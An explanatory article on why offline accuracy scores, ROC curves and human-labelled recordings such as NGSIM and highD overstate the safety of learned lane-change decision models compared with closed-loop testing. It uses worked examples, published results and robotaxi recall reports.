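# Offline Accuracy and Closed-Loop Safety in the Testing of Learned Lane-Change and Driving Models

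## What a lane-change model decides and the two ways to test it

A driving decision model is a learned program that turns the current traffic situation into a choice, such as changing lane, or into a planned path. Researchers build these models for automated cars, driver-assistance systems and traffic simulators, and they test them in two ways. In offline evaluation, they run the model on recorded traffic and compare its outputs with what the human drivers did. In closed-loop evaluation, they let the model drive, in a simulator or on a road, so that its actions affect the situations it faces next. Offline evaluation takes far fewer resources and produces familiar statistics such as accuracy. Some researchers have taken a high score as evidence that a car acting on the model would be safe.

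Lane changing is a convenient test case because the decision has few inputs and only three possible outcomes. It also matters for safety. *A review of vehicle lane change decisions in human–machine mixed driving environments* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) cites an official estimate that lane changes are involved in 240,000 to 610,000 crashes a year in the United States, with at least 60,000 injuries.

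### From gaps and speeds to steering

Drivers change lanes either because they must, when a lane ends or an exit is coming up, or because they want to go faster. The second kind, the discretionary lane change, is harder to model because it can happen anywhere along the road.

Suppose a model controls, or would control, a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) in the middle lane of a motorway. This car is called the ego vehicle. Whether it should move left depends on four other cars, the ones directly ahead and behind in both its own lane and the left lane. The car ahead in its own lane is 40 metres away and travelling at 25 m/s. In the left lane, the car ahead is 60 metres away and travelling at 33 m/s, and the car behind is 45 metres back and travelling at 35 m/s.

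*A Learning-based Discretionary Lane-Change Decision-Making Model with Driving Style Awareness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) presents a model that takes in a scene like this as ten numbers. Three measure what the driver stands to gain. The ego vehicle is closing on the car ahead at 5 m/s, and the left lane is moving 8 m/s faster than that car and has 20 metres more room. A fourth measures discomfort as the gap ahead minus the distance the ego vehicle covers in a safe time headway, or d − v·t. With a headway of two seconds, that is 40 − 30 × 2 = −20, so the car ahead is 20 metres closer than the driver would like. Two more measure the safety of the move, using the distance to the car behind in the left lane (45 metres) and the speed difference (30 − 35 = −5 m/s, so that car is gaining). The remaining four repeat the comparison for the right lane, where a line of lorries leaves nothing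 to gain. None of the ten numbers describes the car behind the ego vehicle in its own lane.

Zhang and colleagues add a statistical summary of how the ego vehicle and its neighbours moved over the previous two seconds, as a proxy for driving style. A neural network uses all these inputs to compute three probabilities, for example 0.20 for keeping the lane, 0.75 for going left and 0.05 for going right. The decision is the option with the highest probability.

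The model of Zhang and colleagues outputs only a decision, such as "left". A planner, meaning a model or set of rules that outputs the path for the next few seconds, then has to draw a line from the centre of one lane to the centre of the other, and a controller has to turn that path into steering and acceleration. Even a faultless decision could therefore still be executed badly.

They trained the network by supervised learning to imitate human drivers. Each training example pairs a recorded situation with the driver's choice, and training adjusts the network until it gives that choice a high probability. Reinforcement learning needs no recorded human choices. Instead, the designer writes a reward function, which might add points for speed and smoothness and subtract many more for a collision. The model then tries actions, usually in a simulator, until it finds ones that earn a high total.

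Studies in this field often use two collections of recorded traffic, NGSIM and highD. NGSIM gives each vehicle's position every tenth of a second, taken from cameras over four American roads in 2005 and 2006. The US Department of Transportation publishes it as ITS JPO's *Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) Vehicle Trajectories and Supporting Data*. *The highD Dataset* (Krajewski, Bock and colleagues, 2018) describes the paths of 110,000 vehicles, extracted from 16.5 hours of video filmed by drones beside German motorways at six places.

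### Three uses, one set of scores

The term "lane-change model" covers programs that do different jobs. Some predict what another driver will do next. *DNC-IMM* (2026) measures how accurately a model distinguishes lane keeping from left and right lane changes one, two and three seconds before a vehicle crosses the line. In *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework*, Asamoah, Kyem and colleagues (2026) forecast the manoeuvre and path of every relevant vehicle in a local scene, and predict the manoeuvre correctly in about 90% of cases on two NGSIM roads. Other programs provide realistic drivers for traffic simulators, which engineers use to study traffic flow. Still others choose the ego vehicle's own manoeuvres.

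One accuracy figure can be used for all of these, which hides how much their standards of success differ. A good predictor correctly forecasts what another driver will do, including a reckless cut-in. A traffic simulator also needs reckless drivers, about as often as they occur on the road. Calling a model good amounts to claiming that its actions are safe only when it chooses for the ego vehicle, because its output then becomes the car's own action. Yet the usual scoring gives a model credit for copying a driver's dangerous lane change.

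Huang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Data-Driven Modeling of Human Drivers' Lane-Changing Decisions*, similarly distinguish models of human behaviour from models meant to improve automated vehicles. They conclude that imitation may be enough for traffic simulation but that vehicle control demands more. This distinction is easy to blur in practice, and Zhang and colleagues offer a single model for both automated driving and traffic simulation.

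Regulators treat automated lane changes as a safety matter. In May 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into the automated driving company Avride after 16 crashes in Texas, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. According to The Machine Record's online registry entry *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, the agency cited cars changing lanes into the path of other vehicles, failing to stop, and hitting stationary objects. In August, Avride recalled 223 vehicles because their software might change lanes or merge without yielding or keeping a safe distance.

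A predictor's bad forecast can cause a crash once a planner acts on it. In April 2025 an empty Zoox robotaxi hit a passenger car in Las Vegas, without injuries. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), the defect arose when another car edged out of a driveway and then stopped. Above 40 miles an hour, the software could confidently but wrongly predict that the other car would continue into the lane. It might then plan a path based on that forecast and be unable to respond in time. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* describes a similar fault in forecasting the motion of a vehicle being towed at an odd angle. When Cruise, another robotaxi company, recalled software that could mispredict how buses and tractor-trailers would move, NHTSA (2023) wrote, "Inaccurately predicting the movement of other vehicles increases the risk of a crash."

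How much the risk increases depends on the planner. The same wrong forecast would add less risk if the planner slowed for any car edging out of a driveway, so a prediction score cannot show whether the whole car is safe.

### The same two seconds, tested twice

Suppose the motorway scene comes from a recording in which the human driver stayed in lane and braked gently, meaning to pull out after the fast car on the left had passed. Given the scene at the start, the model outputs "left".

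In offline evaluation (many papers call it open-loop evaluation), the tester marks that output as an error. One second later the model receives the next recorded scene, in which the human's car is still in the middle lane and has slowed to 28 m/s. The model's earlier "left" had no effect on this scene. The model now outputs "keep", and "keep" again a second later, so it has matched the driver in two cases out of three.

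In closed-loop evaluation, the planner receives the same "left" decision and the car starts to change lanes. One second later, the model receives a scene that is not in the recording, because its own decision produced that scene. In the figures below, the other cars are assumed to hold their speed.

| Time | Offline: the recorded scene | Closed loop: the scene the model has produced |
|---|---|---|
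| 0 s | 30 m/s; 40 m to the car ahead; 45 m to the car behind on the left | The same |
| 1 s | 28 m/s; 36 m ahead; 39 m behind; in the middle lane | 30 m/s; 35 m ahead; 40 m behind; drifting left |
| 2 s | 26 m/s; 34 m ahead; 31 m behind; in the middle lane | 30 m/s; 30 m ahead; 35 m behind; crossing the line |

At two seconds, the ego vehicle is straddling the lane line. At current speeds, the car behind on the left would reach it in seven seconds (35 metres divided by 5 m/s). This is the time to collision, or TTC. The slower car ahead is six seconds away, so the ego vehicle has to finish the move or brake. The outcome depends largely on the driver behind. If that driver eases off the accelerator, the lane change delays them only briefly and the offline "error" was harmless, but if they are not paying attention, there may be hard braking or a crash. In a simulator, another program has to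 supply the driver's response, which introduces its own errors.

The two tests also use different measures. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) reviews systems in which a neural network makes the main driving decisions. It found that offline tests mostly measured the average error in outputs such as steering angle and speed. Closed-loop tests measured the share of trips completed, the number of collisions and other infractions, and the distance driven between them.

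The recording of the motorway scene shows what happened when the driver stayed in lane, but not how the "left" would have turned out, so developers can interpret disagreements with the driver as they like. *DRNet* (2023) presents a lane-change model trained by reinforcement learning and compares its choices with 200 NGSIM cases, half of them lane changes. Based on the mismatches, it describes the model as a fairly "sharp-witted driver" that quickly takes opportunities a conservative driver would miss. Zhang and colleagues examined their own model's mismatches and described it as a "conservative driver" that tends to stay in lane. Both descriptions may well be accurate, but no car carried out the disputed choices in either comparison, so developers can present both boldness and caution as strengths.

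### What published models report

The lane-change survey by Huang and colleagues includes a table of twelve models and how each was validated. Eight were trained by supervised learning, and six of those have an accuracy figure. Four have a true positive rate, sometimes called recall, which is the share of actual lane changes that the model predicts. Three have a ROC curve or the area under one, which summarises how the true positive rate trades off against false alarms. The other four models were trained by reinforcement learning and have no accuracy figure. Their developers reported quantities such as average speed, the smallest distance between vehicles, distance travelled and TTC. The two groups clearly differ, but the twelve models were chosen as examples from several hundred papers, so they cannot establish what share of the field follows this pattern.

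The choice of test depends on how the model learns. A supervised model learns from recorded human choices, so the natural test is to compare its choices with others from the same recordings. A reinforcement-learning model may learn to drive safely in a way that looks nothing like the recorded driving, so Tampuu and colleagues consider offline evaluation unsuitable for such models. *DRNet* shows that developers sometimes still compare them with recorded driving.

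One entry in the table is a direct example of inferring safety from accuracy. For a lane-change assistance model by Hou and colleagues, the survey lists safety as the objective and accuracy, true positive rate and true negative rate (the share of lane-keeping cases that the model gets right) as the validation. None of these three statistics measures gaps, closing speeds or collisions, but Huang and colleagues write that the model's higher accuracy and lower false positive rate significantly improve the safety of lane-changing decisions.

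Only one of the eight supervised models, that of Zhang and colleagues, is also evaluated on TTC. They report that it agrees with human drivers in 98.66% of test cases and argue that it is safer than humans. Their evidence comes from lane changes that human drivers made. Where the model would have stayed in lane, the human's change worsened the TTC of the car behind in the new lane 41.41% of the time, compared with 31.37% where the model would also have changed lanes. This suggests that the model avoids some of the riskier changes. But the test was offline, so no car stayed behind the slower vehicle when the model would have, and the risk of staying is unknown. Nearly a third of the changes that the model would also have made still worsened TTC for the car behind.

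This practice has continued since the survey. The papers on the two 2026 prediction models above both report accuracy, and Asamoah and colleagues also report RMSE, the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and recorded values. They report a lower collision rate as well, where a collision is an overlap between the paths that the model forecasts for different vehicles. This rate is useful for checking whether a predictor's forecasts are consistent with one another, but it is not a crash rate.

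Huang and colleagues make three complaints about how researchers validate lane-change models. Researchers have no common baseline model, so claims that one model is better are hard to check and easy to overstate. They also lack a systematic framework for evaluation, although traffic flow, driver behaviour and road conditions all affect a lane change at once. Finally, many researchers judge performance by accuracy alone, when safety, stability and robustness are just as important on a real road.

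They propose a fuller standard with several kinds of indicator as a remedy. That would help, but their first complaint could be fully resolved without any model driving. If every developer tested against the same baseline on the same highD recordings, the comparison would be fair, but it would rank models by how well they match German motorway drivers. Their complaint about accuracy is more fundamental, because a safety indicator has to measure what happens after the ego vehicle acts, and a recording contains that only for the actions the human driver took.

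## Accuracy, true positive rate and ROC curves

Most figures that developers report for supervised lane-change models come from the confusion matrix, a table of counts. The tester fills it in by cutting a recording into short windows and scoring the model on each one. Many models distinguish left from right lane changes, but the arithmetic is easier to follow with only two outcomes: the driver changed lanes or did not.

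Suppose a test set contains 10,000 one-second windows, a little under three hours of driving. The driver changes lanes in 100 of them and stays in lane in the other 9,900. A model correctly predicts 95 of the 100 lane changes but also predicts a change in 495 windows where the driver stayed in lane.

| | Model predicts a change | Model predicts keeping the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Driver changed lanes (100) | 95 true positives | 5 false negatives |
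| Driver kept the lane (9,900) | 495 false positives | 9,405 true negatives |

Four statistics follow from these counts:

- Accuracy is the share of all windows that the model gets right: (95 + 9,405) / 10,000 = 95%.
- The true positive rate, or recall, is 95 / 100 = 95%.
- The false positive rate is the share of lane-keeping windows in which it wrongly predicts a change: 495 / 9,900 = 5%.
- Precision is the share of predicted lane changes that really happened: 95 / (95 + 495) = 16%.

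This model is 95% accurate, yet about five in every six of its predicted lane changes are wrong. The model detects nearly all lane changes, but they are so rare that the small share of lane-keeping windows it mislabels outnumbers them. A program that always predicted "keep lane" would be 99% accurate, but its true positive rate would be zero.

One lane change per hundred windows is close to the real frequency. Krajewski and colleagues count more than 11,000 lane changes in highD's 447 hours of driving, so about 0.7% of one-second windows contain one. Their figures for NGSIM give a similar share. Many prediction tasks also count a window as positive if a lane change follows within a few seconds, and a three-second limit raises the highD share to about 2%.

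If the tester keeps the 100 lane-change windows but draws only 100 of the lane-keeping ones at random, the same model should produce 95 true positives and about 5 false positives. Its accuracy is still 95% and both rates are unchanged, but its precision is now 95%. Moving from this balanced sample to real traffic cuts precision from 95% to 16% without changing accuracy. A car that acted on the model's prediction for every window would start an unwanted lane change about every 20 seconds of lane keeping.

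### Averages that hide the hard cases

Real benchmarks show the same effect. *Predicting highway lane-changing maneuvers* (Khelfa, Ba and Tordeux, 2022) compared seventeen methods on two-lane stretches of highD, where about 9% of the sampled cars changed lanes. For the move back from the fast lane to the slow one, a support vector machine (a classifier that fits the widest boundary between two classes) had a total error of 4.3%, and a small neural network had 4.2%. Despite this nearly equal accuracy, the support vector machine missed 50.9% of the lane changes and the neural network missed 33.3%. Their total errors were close because the support vector machine had fewer false positives, 0.5% against 1.9%.

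Those methods used only distances and speeds along the road, measured two seconds before the car crossed the line. Khelfa and colleagues used more inputs and a combination of algorithms to predict lane changes four seconds ahead. Their total error was about 2%, which they present as accuracy above 98%, but the same system missed 12.2% of overtaking moves and 20.5% of moves back to the slow lane.

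Accuracy leaves out even more in city driving. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) scored three trained networks on 1,816 dashboard-camera videos from the Berkeley DeepDrive Video dataset (BDDV). Each network chose between accelerating, braking, turning left and turning right. One was a feedforward network, which has no memory of earlier frames, and the other two included an LSTM, a component that carries information from one frame to the next. The table gives their accuracy in per cent.

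| Part of the data | Feedforward | CNN + LSTM | FCN + LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 78.0 | 81.8 | 83.3 |
| Straight driving | 90.0 | 90.2 | 90.4 |
| Stops | 72.0 | 78.1 | 80.7 |
| Turns | 32.4 | 49.3 | 50.7 |
| All data, weighted by speed | 80.7 | 83.0 | 83.6 |
| Turns, weighted by speed | 27.7 | 43.2 | 44.4 |

The networks' overall accuracy is 78 to 83%, but their accuracy in turns is only 32 to 51%. Overall accuracy understates how much the networks differ in turns, where the best and worst are 18.3 percentage points apart, compared with 0.4 points on straight driving. Codevilla and colleagues call the error in turns the most informative of these figures. They also compared the offline scores of 45 other models with how well those models drove in simulation.

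A dataset dominated by one answer can reward a model that ignores the images. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, examined a popular set of driving questions for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In 78.6% of the multiple-choice questions about the ego vehicle's next movement, the right answer was "Going Straight", so a model could score over 70% by always choosing it. The researchers resampled the data to even out the answers. On the new questions, with four options each, seven models available at the time scored between 23.0% and 36.5%, while people scored 69.5%. When the researchers replaced the images with black ones, four of the seven models scored higher than they had with the real images. A balanced test was appropriate here because it exposed guessing that the original mix of answers had rewarded.

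### Balanced samples in lane-change research

Balancing the classes also makes sense in training. A network trained on ordinary traffic can reach a low error by favouring "keep", and Huang and colleagues note that missing a lane change may be much worse than a false alarm. Their survey describes one study that tried various ratios and found 1:1 best for detecting lane changes, and another that used SMOTE, which generates synthetic examples of the rarer class. The driving-style model of Zhang and colleagues, described earlier, was trained on data in which each lane change appeared sixteen times.

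Test data with the same artificial balance can overstate precision. *DRNet* uses 200 NGSIM test cases, half of them lane changes, and gives no rule for how the cases were selected. The model matched 96 of the 100 changes and 87 of the 100 stays, for an accuracy of 91.5% and a precision of 88%. At the same rates, the example above, with one lane change per hundred windows, would produce 96 true positives and 1,287 false positives, and precision would be 7%.

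A hundred lane-keeping cases are also too few to measure a false positive rate as low as a car needs. DRNet's measured rate was 13%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 21%. Even no false positives in 100 cases would show only that the true rate was probably below 3%. At 3%, a car that decides once a second would make an unwanted lane change about every 33 seconds.

Yuan (2023), in *A Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Methods for Lane Change Intention Recognition*, used CitySim, another collection of drone recordings. The dataset combined 37,570 lane-change sequences with 18,000 lane-keeping sequences, drawn at random "to maintain data balance", so lane keeping made up only a third of the data. Two models built from many decision trees, XGBoost and LightGBM, reached 98.42% and 98.32% accuracy. According to the results table, their false positive rates were 0.12%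 and 5.02%. At one decision a second, this would mean an unwanted lane change every 14 minutes with XGBoost and every 20 seconds with LightGBM.

The XGBoost figure may be a mistake. Yuan writes that false lane changes significantly affected the accuracy of all four models tested, which hardly fits a rate of 0.12%. Precision and recall may be swapped in that row. Accuracy would not reveal a swap, because it depends on the number of errors, not on whether they are false positives or false negatives.

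De Cristofaro, Hofbaur and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Lane Change Intentions of Human Drivers*, trained several networks on highD to predict whether a vehicle would change lanes within a set time. Both the training and test data had equal numbers of lane changes and lane-keeping cases. With three seconds of observed motion as input, their best network, a transformer, was 96.73% accurate when predicting up to three seconds ahead. The same network design, also using highD data, was 82.79% accurate when predicting up to six seconds ahead.

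Lane changes were harder to predict further ahead, and the transformer began to miss those more than two or three seconds away, whatever the limit. In the last few seconds before a lane change, the car has often begun to drift towards the line. Khelfa and colleagues found that prediction two seconds ahead was almost free of errors when the inputs included sideways speed and acceleration. An accuracy figure for lane-change prediction therefore depends heavily on how many of these late, easy cases the test contains.

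De Cristofaro and colleagues publish full confusion matrices for a version of the transformer with two seconds of input, so we can estimate how it would perform if lane changes were as frequent as they are in real driving.

| Limit on looking ahead | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision, balanced test | Precision, estimated for highD traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 96% | 2.7% | 97% | about 42% |
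| 6 seconds | 83% | 14.8% | 83% | about 19% |

The last column assumes that 2% of moments in highD fall within three seconds before a lane change and 4% within six, and that the error rates stay the same. These forecasts are about other vehicles, so a false positive might make a planner brake for a cut-in that never happens, but it would not send the ego vehicle into the next lane.

### Two models with the same matrix

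Using real class frequencies would correct the precision figure, but precision would still not measure safety. Suppose that Model A and Model B both produce the matrix at the start of this section, and that all 495 of Model A's false positives occur when the next lane is empty for a long way back. A car that acted on them would change lanes needlessly and annoy its passengers.

Model B has 490 false positives of the same harmless kind. The other five occur when a car in the next lane is 15 metres behind and closing at 10 metres per second. That car would close the gap in 1.5 seconds, but a lane change usually takes three to five seconds. In under three hours of driving, Model B would cause five emergencies and Model A would cause none.

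Both models have an accuracy of 95%, a true positive rate of 95%, a false positive rate of 5% and a precision of 16%. Other statistics calculated from the same four counts would not distinguish the models either. The recording included the gap and the closing speed, but the tester discarded them when entering each window in the confusion matrix as right or wrong.

DRNet shows why this matters for a real model. Its designers added a filter that removes potentially dangerous actions before the model chooses one, so its 13 extra lane changes may all have been into safe gaps. If so, the 13% false positive rate makes the model look worse than it is. If the filter failed in even one of those cases, the same 13% makes it look better. (Some of the 13 may also have been sensible moves that the driver happened not to make, which is a problem with the labels.)

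### ROC curves

Most models output a probability, and the developer picks a threshold above which it counts as a predicted lane change. A lower threshold catches more lane changes but raises more false alarms. A confusion matrix describes the model at one threshold, while the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. The example model is one point on such a curve, with a false positive rate of 5% and a true positive rate of 95%.

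The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, summarizes the curve in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen lane-change window gets a higher score than a randomly chosen lane-keeping window. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

ROC curves are appealing partly because each rate is calculated within one class, so the curve stays the same however rare lane changes are. Khelfa and colleagues use ROC curves for this reason, although they draw theirs by retraining each algorithm on samples with a different class balance, not by moving a threshold. Independence from class balance is useful for comparing algorithms across datasets but is a drawback for judging a car, because when lane changes are rare, even a 5% false positive rate produces many unwanted manoeuvres.

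The AUC also averages over thresholds that nobody would use. Suppose a developer will accept one unwanted lane change per thousand seconds of lane keeping, or about one every 17 minutes, which is generous. If the model makes one decision a second, its false positive rate must be 0.1% or less. Nearly all of the AUC comes from the other 99.9% of the horizontal axis, where the false positive rate is too high for this car.

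Ranking models by AUC can therefore put the less useful one first. One model's ROC curve might rise steeply to a true positive rate of 60% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, then run straight to the top right corner, giving an AUC of 0.80. A second model's curve might run straight from the origin to a true positive rate of 95% at a false positive rate of 5%, then straight to the same corner, giving an AUC of 0.95. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, however, the second model detects only 2% of lane changes, so a developer who needs a rate that low should prefer the first.

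Measuring the area only over the usable range would fix that ranking but would not separate Model A from Model B. If the two models produce the same scores and differ only in which lane-keeping windows receive the high ones, their ROC curves match at every threshold. The AUC weights all lane-keeping windows equally, whether the next lane is empty or a fast car is about to enter it.

### What better scores repair

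Researchers have known about these weaknesses for years and have proposed several fixes. The simplest is to plot precision against recall instead of plotting the ROC curve. The example model sits near the ideal corner of a ROC plot, but a precision-recall plot would show that its precision is only 16% at high recall. This only works if lane changes are as common in the test data as in real driving. On DRNet's balanced sample, the plot would show a misleadingly high precision of 88%.

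Some single-number metrics give rare classes more weight than accuracy does. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and is 0.28 for the example model. Asamoah and colleagues report a macro F1 score, which averages the F1 scores for keeping the lane, going left and going right. They consider it more informative than accuracy when class sizes are uneven.

*Predicting Future Lane Changes of Other Highway Vehicles using RNN-based Deep Models* (2018) describes overall accuracy as "not very useful" for the same reason and adds two other measures. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy of the three classes, so a model that always predicts "keep" scores only a third. The example model, which has two classes, would still score 95%. Positive lane-change accuracy leaves out the lane-keeping samples, so false alarms during lane keeping don't lower it.

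Another repair is to score whole events instead of windows. The estimate of an unwanted lane change every 20 seconds assumes that false positives are scattered. If the 495 came in 33 runs of 15 seconds each, the car would face 33 false alarms, or one every five minutes. *Attention-based Lane Change Prediction* (2019) proposes four event measures for this purpose, because a car's controller usually reacts to the first prediction:

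- delay, the time from the start of the labelled event to the start of the prediction;
- overlap, the share of the event that the earliest prediction covers;
- frequency, the number of separate predictions per event, which for lane keeping means the number of false alarms;
- misses, the lane changes that the model never predicts.

*Explicit Domain Adaptation with Loosely Coupled Samples* (2020) uses three of these and gives false alarms the most weight, on the grounds that a controller has to react to every one.

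The result of event scoring can depend on the rule for what counts as a correct prediction. *Long-Term Prediction of Lane Change Maneuver Through a Multilayer Perceptron* (2020) criticises an earlier study that accepted a prediction if the vehicle changed lanes at any time in the following eight seconds. Under that rule, a program that predicted a lane change for one second in every eight, regardless of traffic, would catch every lane change. The paper itself counts a lane change as correctly predicted only if every prediction over a fixed period before it is positive. It calls the share of lane changes that meet this rule "prediction accuracy", although by the definitions above this is a true positive rate. Readers therefore have to check how each paper defines "accuracy" before comparing results.

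In a calibrated model, about 75% of the cases given a 75% chance of a lane change turn out to be lane changes. Training on balanced data makes a model overestimate the chance of a lane change in real traffic, where lane changes are rare. If a network is calibrated on equal numbers of both classes, an output of 75% means odds of 3 to 1. In real traffic, where the starting odds of a lane change are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, the same output means odds of 3 to 99, or about 3%. The developer can apply this correction without retraining, provided that only the frequency of lane changes differs between the training data and real traffic.

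One common score for probabilities is the negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. It penalizes confident mistakes. A prediction that gave the true outcome 40% scores 0.9, and one that gave it 1% scores 4.6. *Predicting Vehicle Behaviors Over An Extended Horizon Using Behavior Interaction Network* (2019) reports it alongside precision and recall. A model can be well calibrated but useless. In the example, a model that gave every window a 1% chance of a lane change would be perfectly calibrated. The model also estimates the probability that a human driver would change lanes, which differs from the probability that the change would be safe.

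Calibrated probabilities make it possible to weigh the harm of each kind of error. Let p be the probability that a lane change is right, F the harm of an unwanted change and M the harm of a missed one. The expected harm is (1 − p) × F for changing lanes and p × M for staying, so the car should change lanes only if p is greater than F / (F + M). If an unwanted change is ten times as bad as a missed one, the threshold is 91%. A network trained on balanced data would have to output 99.9% for the calibrated probability to reach that threshold.

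How heavily to weight each type of error depends on what the model is for. When a model predicts other vehicles, a miss can be the worse error, because the ego vehicle may not brake for a cut-in. *Predicting Vehicle Behaviors Over An Extended Horizon* treats a miss in the last 1.5 seconds before a lane change as critical and "extremely dangerous". It also singles out false alarms more than 5.5 seconds ahead, but only as a disturbance. When the model chooses the ego vehicle's own manoeuvre, missing a chance to overtake usually wastes a little time, but an unwanted lane change may cause a crash, so a weighting that suits prediction would be dangerous here.

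Weighting errors in a plausible way can also mislead. Codevilla and colleagues weighted the BDDV errors by speed, since mistakes at high speed tend to matter more. Accuracy in turns fell by about five or six points for every network, but overall accuracy rose slightly, probably because fast driving is mostly straight and easy. The weighting also made the feedforward network look closer to the other networks in overall accuracy.

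Model A and Model B still score the same if every false positive is weighted equally. To separate them, the tester has to weight each error individually, using the gap and the closing speed at that moment. The recording contains both, so the tester can do this offline, and it would identify Model B's five dangerous decisions. The weights would still depend on a guess about whether the driver behind would have braked, because in the recording nobody pulled out in front of that driver.

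## The recorded human choice as the correct answer

Accuracy, true positive rate and the ROC curve all require a correct answer for each window, and testers take that answer from what one driver did on one occasion. The recording does not contain the driver's decision, so testers have to infer it from the car's path. The resulting label may misstate what the driver did, and even an accurate label may be a poor guide to what an automated car should do.

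### Where a lane change starts

A recording shows when a car crosses the lane line, but the driver decided to move some time earlier. Thiemann, Treiber and Kesting (2008), in *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data*, call the moment of decision impossible to measure. Researchers therefore place the start of a lane change by rule, and their rules differ:

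- Arbabi, Dixit and colleagues (2020), in *Lane-Change Initiation and Planning Approach for Highly Automated Driving on Freeways*, take the moment when the car's sideways speed exceeds 0.1 metres per second.
- Huang and colleagues describe a rule that takes the last time before the crossing when the sideways motion changed direction.
- Zhang and colleagues detect the start automatically, then subtract one second for the driver's reaction time.
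- Thiemann and colleagues take the moment when the side of the car enters the new lane, because they can measure it easily.

Suppose a car's centre is 1.8 metres from the line and its side is 0.9 metres from it. The car starts to drift, gaining sideways speed at a steady rate, and its centre reaches the line four seconds later.

| Rule | Start of the lane change |
|---|---|
| Detected start (here 4.0 s) minus one second | 5.0 s before the crossing |
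| Last change of sideways direction | 4.0 s before |
| Sideways speed above 0.1 m/s | 3.6 s before |
| Side of the car enters the new lane | 1.2 s before |

The same model output on the same drive is scored differently under different rules. If a model first outputs "change" 3.8 seconds before the crossing, it is 1.2 seconds late by the rule in the top row, but its first 2.6 seconds of "change" are false positives by the rule in the bottom row.

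Testers can also leave out the seconds whose correct label is doubtful. *Long-Term Prediction of Lane Change Maneuver Through a Multilayer Perceptron* labels the five seconds before a crossing as a lane change and takes its lane-keeping examples from an earlier period. Its best network reached 71% accuracy with a gap of 10 or 15 seconds between the two periods, and did worse with shorter gaps. The gap makes training easier, but it also removes the hardest moments from the test, when a model in use would still have to decide. When the network ran once a second on whole trips, its true positive rate was 62% and its false positive rate was 32%, which would be 65% accuracy on equal numbers of each class.

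A late label can also teach a model to act late. Zhang and colleagues warn that many models treat the moment the vehicle crosses the lane line as the moment of decision. In the motorway scene, the ego vehicle is 40 metres behind a slower car and closing at 5 m/s. If the driver decides at that point and crosses the line four seconds later, still closing at 5 m/s, the gap has shrunk to 20 metres. A model trained on the crossing would learn to begin the manoeuvre at half the distance at which the driver decided.

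### Detecting a change instead of choosing one

Under the 0.1 m/s rule, every car is already moving sideways when its lane change is recorded as starting. A model that received sideways speed as an input could score almost perfectly by comparing it with 0.1 m/s. Arbabi and colleagues list only inputs that describe motion along the road, so their model does not have this shortcut, but many others do. According to *Long-Term Prediction of Lane Change Maneuver Through a Multilayer Perceptron*, earlier models that used sideways position or steering angle typically predicted lane changes only 1.3 to 3.75 seconds ahead. One of them had an F1 score of 98% at 1.9 seconds.

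Detecting that another car has begun to drift is useful because the ego vehicle can brake for it. But this doesn't help a model choose the ego vehicle's own manoeuvre, because once the model is in control, the ego vehicle drifts towards the next lane only if the model has already chosen to go there. A model that chose to change lanes only after detecting this drift would never start a lane change.

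Zhang and colleagues give their model the ego vehicle's sideways speed and acceleration. Their data stop one second before the detected start of the lane change, which excludes the sideways drift if the detection is accurate to within a second. When they removed the summary of the ego vehicle's motion, accuracy fell from 98.66% to 87.54%, which they interpret as evidence that driving style matters.

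The way they selected lane-keeping cases may also explain some of the 11-point drop. They used only vehicles that stayed in one lane for more than 12 seconds, but highD's cameras cover only about 420 metres of road. A car averaging more than 35 m/s (126 km/h) leaves the frame in under 12 seconds, so it can never count as a lane-keeper. High speed alone would therefore identify some of the lane-changers, and the summary of the ego vehicle's motion includes its speed.

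### Tracking errors in NGSIM

Any labelling rule also depends on the tracking software following vehicles correctly. In the NGSIM videos, Thiemann and colleagues saw that the software sometimes placed a vehicle across the lane line and put it back a few time steps later, which adds two lane changes that no driver made. *Spatial-Temporal Map Vehicle Trajectory Detection Using Dynamic Mode Decomposition and Res-UNet+* (2022) gives an example in which a vehicle did change lanes and the software then confused it with another vehicle.

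Speeds and accelerations are less reliable than positions because they are calculated from small differences between successive positions. For random position errors of size σ and readings dt seconds apart, Thiemann and colleagues derive an acceleration error of √6 × σ / dt². At ten readings a second, a position error of one centimetre becomes an acceleration error of about 2.4 m/s², as large as firm braking. Their formula for speed gives a false sideways speed of 0.1 m/s for a position error of 1.4 centimetres. Smoothing reduces these errors, and Arbabi and colleagues smoothed the NGSIM paths before applying their rule.

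Thiemann and colleagues found that about 10% of accelerations in the 2005 NGSIM motorway data exceeded 3 m/s² in either direction, as did two thirds of those in a prototype set from 2003. In *Exploring the impact of microscopic features of traffic on macroscopic patterns*, Punzo (2014) reports that 4.0 to 12.4% of leader–follower pairs in the NGSIM datasets had physically impossible spacing. Punzo also counted eight journal studies of lane changing since 2012 that used NGSIM paths, and only three had filtered them.

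The noise seems to matter more for lane-changing models than for car-following models. Montanino and Punzo (2015), in *Trajectory data reconstruction and simulation-based validation against macroscopic traffic patterns*, fitted both kinds of model to raw and cleaned data. Cleaning changed the parameters of the lane-changing model but had very little effect on the car-following model.

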